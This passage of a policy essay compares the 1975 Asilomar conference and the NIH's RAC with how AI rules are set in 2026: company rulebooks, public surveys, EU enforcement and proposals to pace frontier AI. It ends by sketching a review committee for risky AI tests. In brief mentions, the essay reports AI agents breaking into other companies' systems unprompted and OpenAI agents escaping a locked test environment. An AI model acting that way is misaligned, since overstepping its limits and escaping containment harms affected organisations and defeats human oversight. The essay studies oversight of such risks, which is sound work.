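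Blue and Hogan mainly criticize the 2017 organizers for excluding the public, as the biologists had in 1975. The organizers published the talks, but people outside the invited group could not shape the agenda or the text. Prominent critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, did not take part. Blue and Hogan also argue that the organizers went further than the biologists in one respect, because publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, while people with financial interests in AI coordinated the later one.

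Another part of their argument has held up less well. They considered the focus on superhuman AI a distraction from present harms such as surveillance and discrimination, and described its dangers as abstract and far off. Since then, AI agents have broken into other companies' systems without anyone telling them to. Present harms are no less important, but it is no longer reasonable to treat loss of control as a distant problem. This does not affect the complaint about who took part in the discussions.

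The 2017 AI conference covered a broader range of subjects than the biologists' conference it was modeled on, but this did not bring in people who saw those subjects differently. Its program included jobs, law and the long-term future, whereas the biologists had set aside weapons and human genetic engineering.

By 2000, some participants in the 1975 Asilomar conference had concluded that it was a poor model for later technologies. That year Alexander Capron organized a meeting at Asilomar to mark the conference's 25th anniversary, with philosophers, historians and government officials as well as scientists. According to Blue and Hogan, those present agreed that the old approach no longer suited biotechnology, because opinions had polarized and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. In 2026, opinions on AI are also polarized, and commercial interests also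 undermine AI researchers' claim to govern themselves.

More recent writers draw on different parts of the history. *Agentic Economies* cites the 1975 conference and the later dispute over H5N1 bird flu experiments as evidence that scientists may restrict what they publish when public health is at stake. The Washington Examiner opinion article *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* draws its lesson from failures in overseeing experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous. These experiments may be the closer comparison for AI, since their danger comes from what researchers are deliberately trying to produce.

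### Who sets the rules for AI in 2026

The companies themselves write the best-known rules for AI behavior. OpenAI has its Model Spec, Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026. These documents mainly describe how a model should act, while the kind of question the RAC considered is closer to whether a company should train a more powerful model or run a risky test. The documents are still a useful comparison because they show how much say the companies give outsiders over rules that affect the public.

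OpenAI develops the Model Spec through what it calls an "open internal process". Any employee can comment or propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that when the company reorganized the document around five values in October 2026, it asked members of the public where they disagreed with the new balance.

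OpenAI's most systematic attempt at public input was a survey described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and its rankings agreed with theirs about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

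OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company acknowledged that it had chosen the prompts, that it had not checked the final proposals with the participants, and that the model doing the ranking had already been trained on human preference data, which could have inflated the agreement. Changes to the rules with the most authority, which users cannot override, were less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

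The survey's thousand participants in 19 countries represent the public better than the RAC's few lawyers and ethicists did, but they could not question an expert, hear each other's reasons or vote on the text. James Childress and Capron had more influence than any survey gives its respondents. They were members of the group that had to agree on the RAC's policy on inheritable genetic changes, and so they helped write it over lunch.

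Anthropic has relied more on invited advisers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models as authors, and thanks external reviewers without naming them on the title page. The advisers included specialists in law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. The company has also held discussions with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and hopes these discussions "might inform" the constitution and its training of Claude.

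At least one of these discussions affected Anthropic's research. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes a session about how mentors help people act on their values. Afterward, researchers gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests, though the researchers did not yet know how much of the improvement was due to the reminder and how much to the pause.

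Anthropic said it hoped that an outside community would criticize the constitution it wrote for Claude, and some outsiders have begun to do so. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend tying the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a legal scholar, questions Anthropic's assumption that people will not want to study the details. He argues that if the company considers the document inaccessible to the public, it should have written a more suitable version for them. Anthropic does not have to answer these critics, whereas an investigator who went before the RAC had to reply in writing to the committee's questions before the meeting.

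Governments have more power over AI companies than the RAC ever had over biologists, but they do not always explain how they use it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". By contrast, the RAC after 1997 published its reasons but could not stop anything. Three states have passed laws on developers' safety frameworks, and ARI wants the federal government to hold these frameworks to minimum standards.

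The European Commission has had clearer legal powers since August 2, 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is less certain whether these powers apply to research done before a product's release. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) cites lawyers who think a research exemption protects companies' internal tests. If they are right, the law might not cover the kind of test from which OpenAI's agents escaped.

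| Who decides | Lay members | Open meetings | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, advised by the RAC until 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in minutes and published decisions |
| OpenAI, on the Model Spec | No, but it has surveyed the public | No | In part, including some reasons for rejecting proposals |
| Anthropic, on Claude's constitution | No, but it consults invited groups | No | In part, in the document itself |
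| European Commission | No, though the AI Act of 2024 provides for an advisory forum that includes civil society | Not for enforcement decisions | EU law requires reasons for formal decisions |
| US administration, on model releases | None reported | None reported | No, according to ARI |

### The letter and the proposals of 2026

The employees' statement of July 28, 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", resembles the biologists' letter of 1974 because in both, insiders warned the government about their own field. Willison (2026) quotes its request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,324 signatories by early August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

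The biologists asked for less than the AI employees did, and they gave up more. Eleven biologists named particular experiments and asked everyone, themselves included, to defer them. The AI employees wanted the means to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", in the words of Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Their request does not specify who would decide when slowing down was necessary, or whether the public would have a part in the decision.

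In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing principles for legislation and describing steps that Anthropic had already taken, including a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training. None of the five headings concerns lay members or open meetings.

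David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. There is a case for the charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and a slowdown could preserve its lead. Established companies can also afford auditors more easily than new ones. But the rules would bind Anthropic too, and the leading company has the most to lose from a limit on its strongest models.

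Karpf and Sacks both distrust Amodei's role, but they raise different objections. Karpf thinks regulation is necessary and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. If he is right, the answer to regulatory capture is a regulator that the companies do not control, rather than no regulator.

Companies are nonetheless shaping the debate in Washington. OpenAI published its proposal for federal legislation on June 2, 2026, the day after a White House order on advanced AI. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that Altman met congressional leaders that week and that two members of Congress had a bipartisan draft bill. Anthropic and Google have also published proposals. Hurlbut objected that in 1975 scientists had defined the question before the public could comment, and an AI committee based on a company's draft would have the same problem.

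### A committee on the RAC's pattern

The following sketch is an inference from the RAC's history, not a proposal by any of the authors above.

An AI committee would need a source of authority that did not depend on research grants, such as a law or a condition on the use of large data centers. It would need its own information about what companies were doing, because the RAC suffered badly when investigators did not report injuries. Its scientists would have to include people who understood the systems an AI might damage, since the RAC approved the ice-minus test without enough expertise in ecology. A fixed share of seats would go to people from outside the field, and someone other than the agency promoting AI would appoint them. The committee would also need a procedure for tightening its rules, with a stated standard of evidence.

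Suppose a company wanted to test how well a large group of AI agents could break into computer systems. The review might have six steps.

1. The company files a plan that states what the agents can reach, how it has isolated them, and who can stop the test.
2. Independent evaluators working inside the company check the plan. They approve it themselves if it belongs to a class that the committee has already judged acceptable, much as an IBC approves routine experiments.
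3. If the test is new in some important way, the plan goes to the committee. Members send written questions, and the company must answer before the meeting.
4. The committee discusses working attack methods in a closed session. It discusses the rest in public, including why the test is necessary and who would suffer if the agents got out.
5. The committee votes and publishes its reasons, leaving out dangerous details. A regulator with legal authority makes the final decision by a fixed deadline.
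6. The company reports any escape within days. The committee can then warn other companies and ask the regulator to suspend similar tests.

The evaluators in the second step are the most realistic part of the sketch. Anthropic is already giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. METR has this access because Anthropic agreed to it, so a committee that depended on such evaluators would want a law to guarantee it.

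Review of this kind might not have prevented the escape in July 2026. OpenAI believed it had locked the test environment, and a committee reading the plan would probably have believed so too, just as the RAC approved the plan for Gelsinger's trial. Reviewers might have found a weakness in the isolation by asking good questions, but prompt reporting of the escape would probably do more good, because other companies run similar tests.

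### Objections and replies

Companies could capture the committee. Most people who understand frontier models work, have worked or hope to work for the companies that build them. *Regulating AI* found that industry and government officials were well represented on the state committees and that fewer panels included labor organizations or community groups. The RAC had a similar weakness, since most of its scientists used the technique they were regulating. Even so, in 1982 it rejected a voluntary code that some of the country's leading biologists wanted. AI salaries and shareholdings are a much stronger temptation than a research grant, so an AI committee would need stricter rules on financial interests. It could also copy the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, where residents decided after hearing expert testimony. That would reduce the risk of capture, but members would still depend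 on companies for many of the facts.

Delay worries people who think that a rival company or country will not wait. An investigator who needed the RAC could wait almost three months for its next meeting. That is a long time in AI, where OpenAI writes its Model Spec to describe behavior no more than about three months ahead. But Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the most powerful models, which is about as long as the longest wait for the RAC. Most research would need a much faster answer, which is the reason for letting evaluators approve routine work. This reply to the worry about delay is weakest on foreign competition, because a committee in one country cannot slow research in another, and the agreements that IFP recommends do not yet exist.

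Leaks could do more harm than they did in biotechnology, because they might help a competitor, a foreign government or a criminal. Closed sessions would reduce the risk but also limit public scrutiny, and requiring security clearances could exclude the outsiders the committee was meant to include. The RAC's experience suggests that less has to be secret than companies may claim. In its review of the 2016 CRISPR trial, members spent much of their time on conflicts of interest and the wording of the consent form. An AI committee could likewise ask in public who profits from a test, who can halt it and whether the company has told the people at risk, while keeping the technical details of an attack private.

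The hardest objection to answer is that a committee like the RAC may lose its authority. The RAC lost its powers in stages between 1997 and 2019, and agency officials could make every change without asking Congress. A statute would protect an AI committee better, but Robert Cook-Deegan's comparison with German law suggests that statutes are also harder to correct. Congress could establish the committee and set its budget and access to information by law, while leaving the technical rules to a regulator that could revise them every few months.

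Some loss of authority would be healthy for an AI review committee. The RAC was right to stop examining routine work with *E. coli* K-12, and a committee that still reviewed every AI experiment after most had proved harmless would deserve the same complaints that gene therapists made. The law could require published evidence before the committee stopped reviewing a class of cases, and let it resume if the evidence changed. In 2019 the NIH had no duty to resume review, and it stopped collecting the reports that might have shown a need for it.
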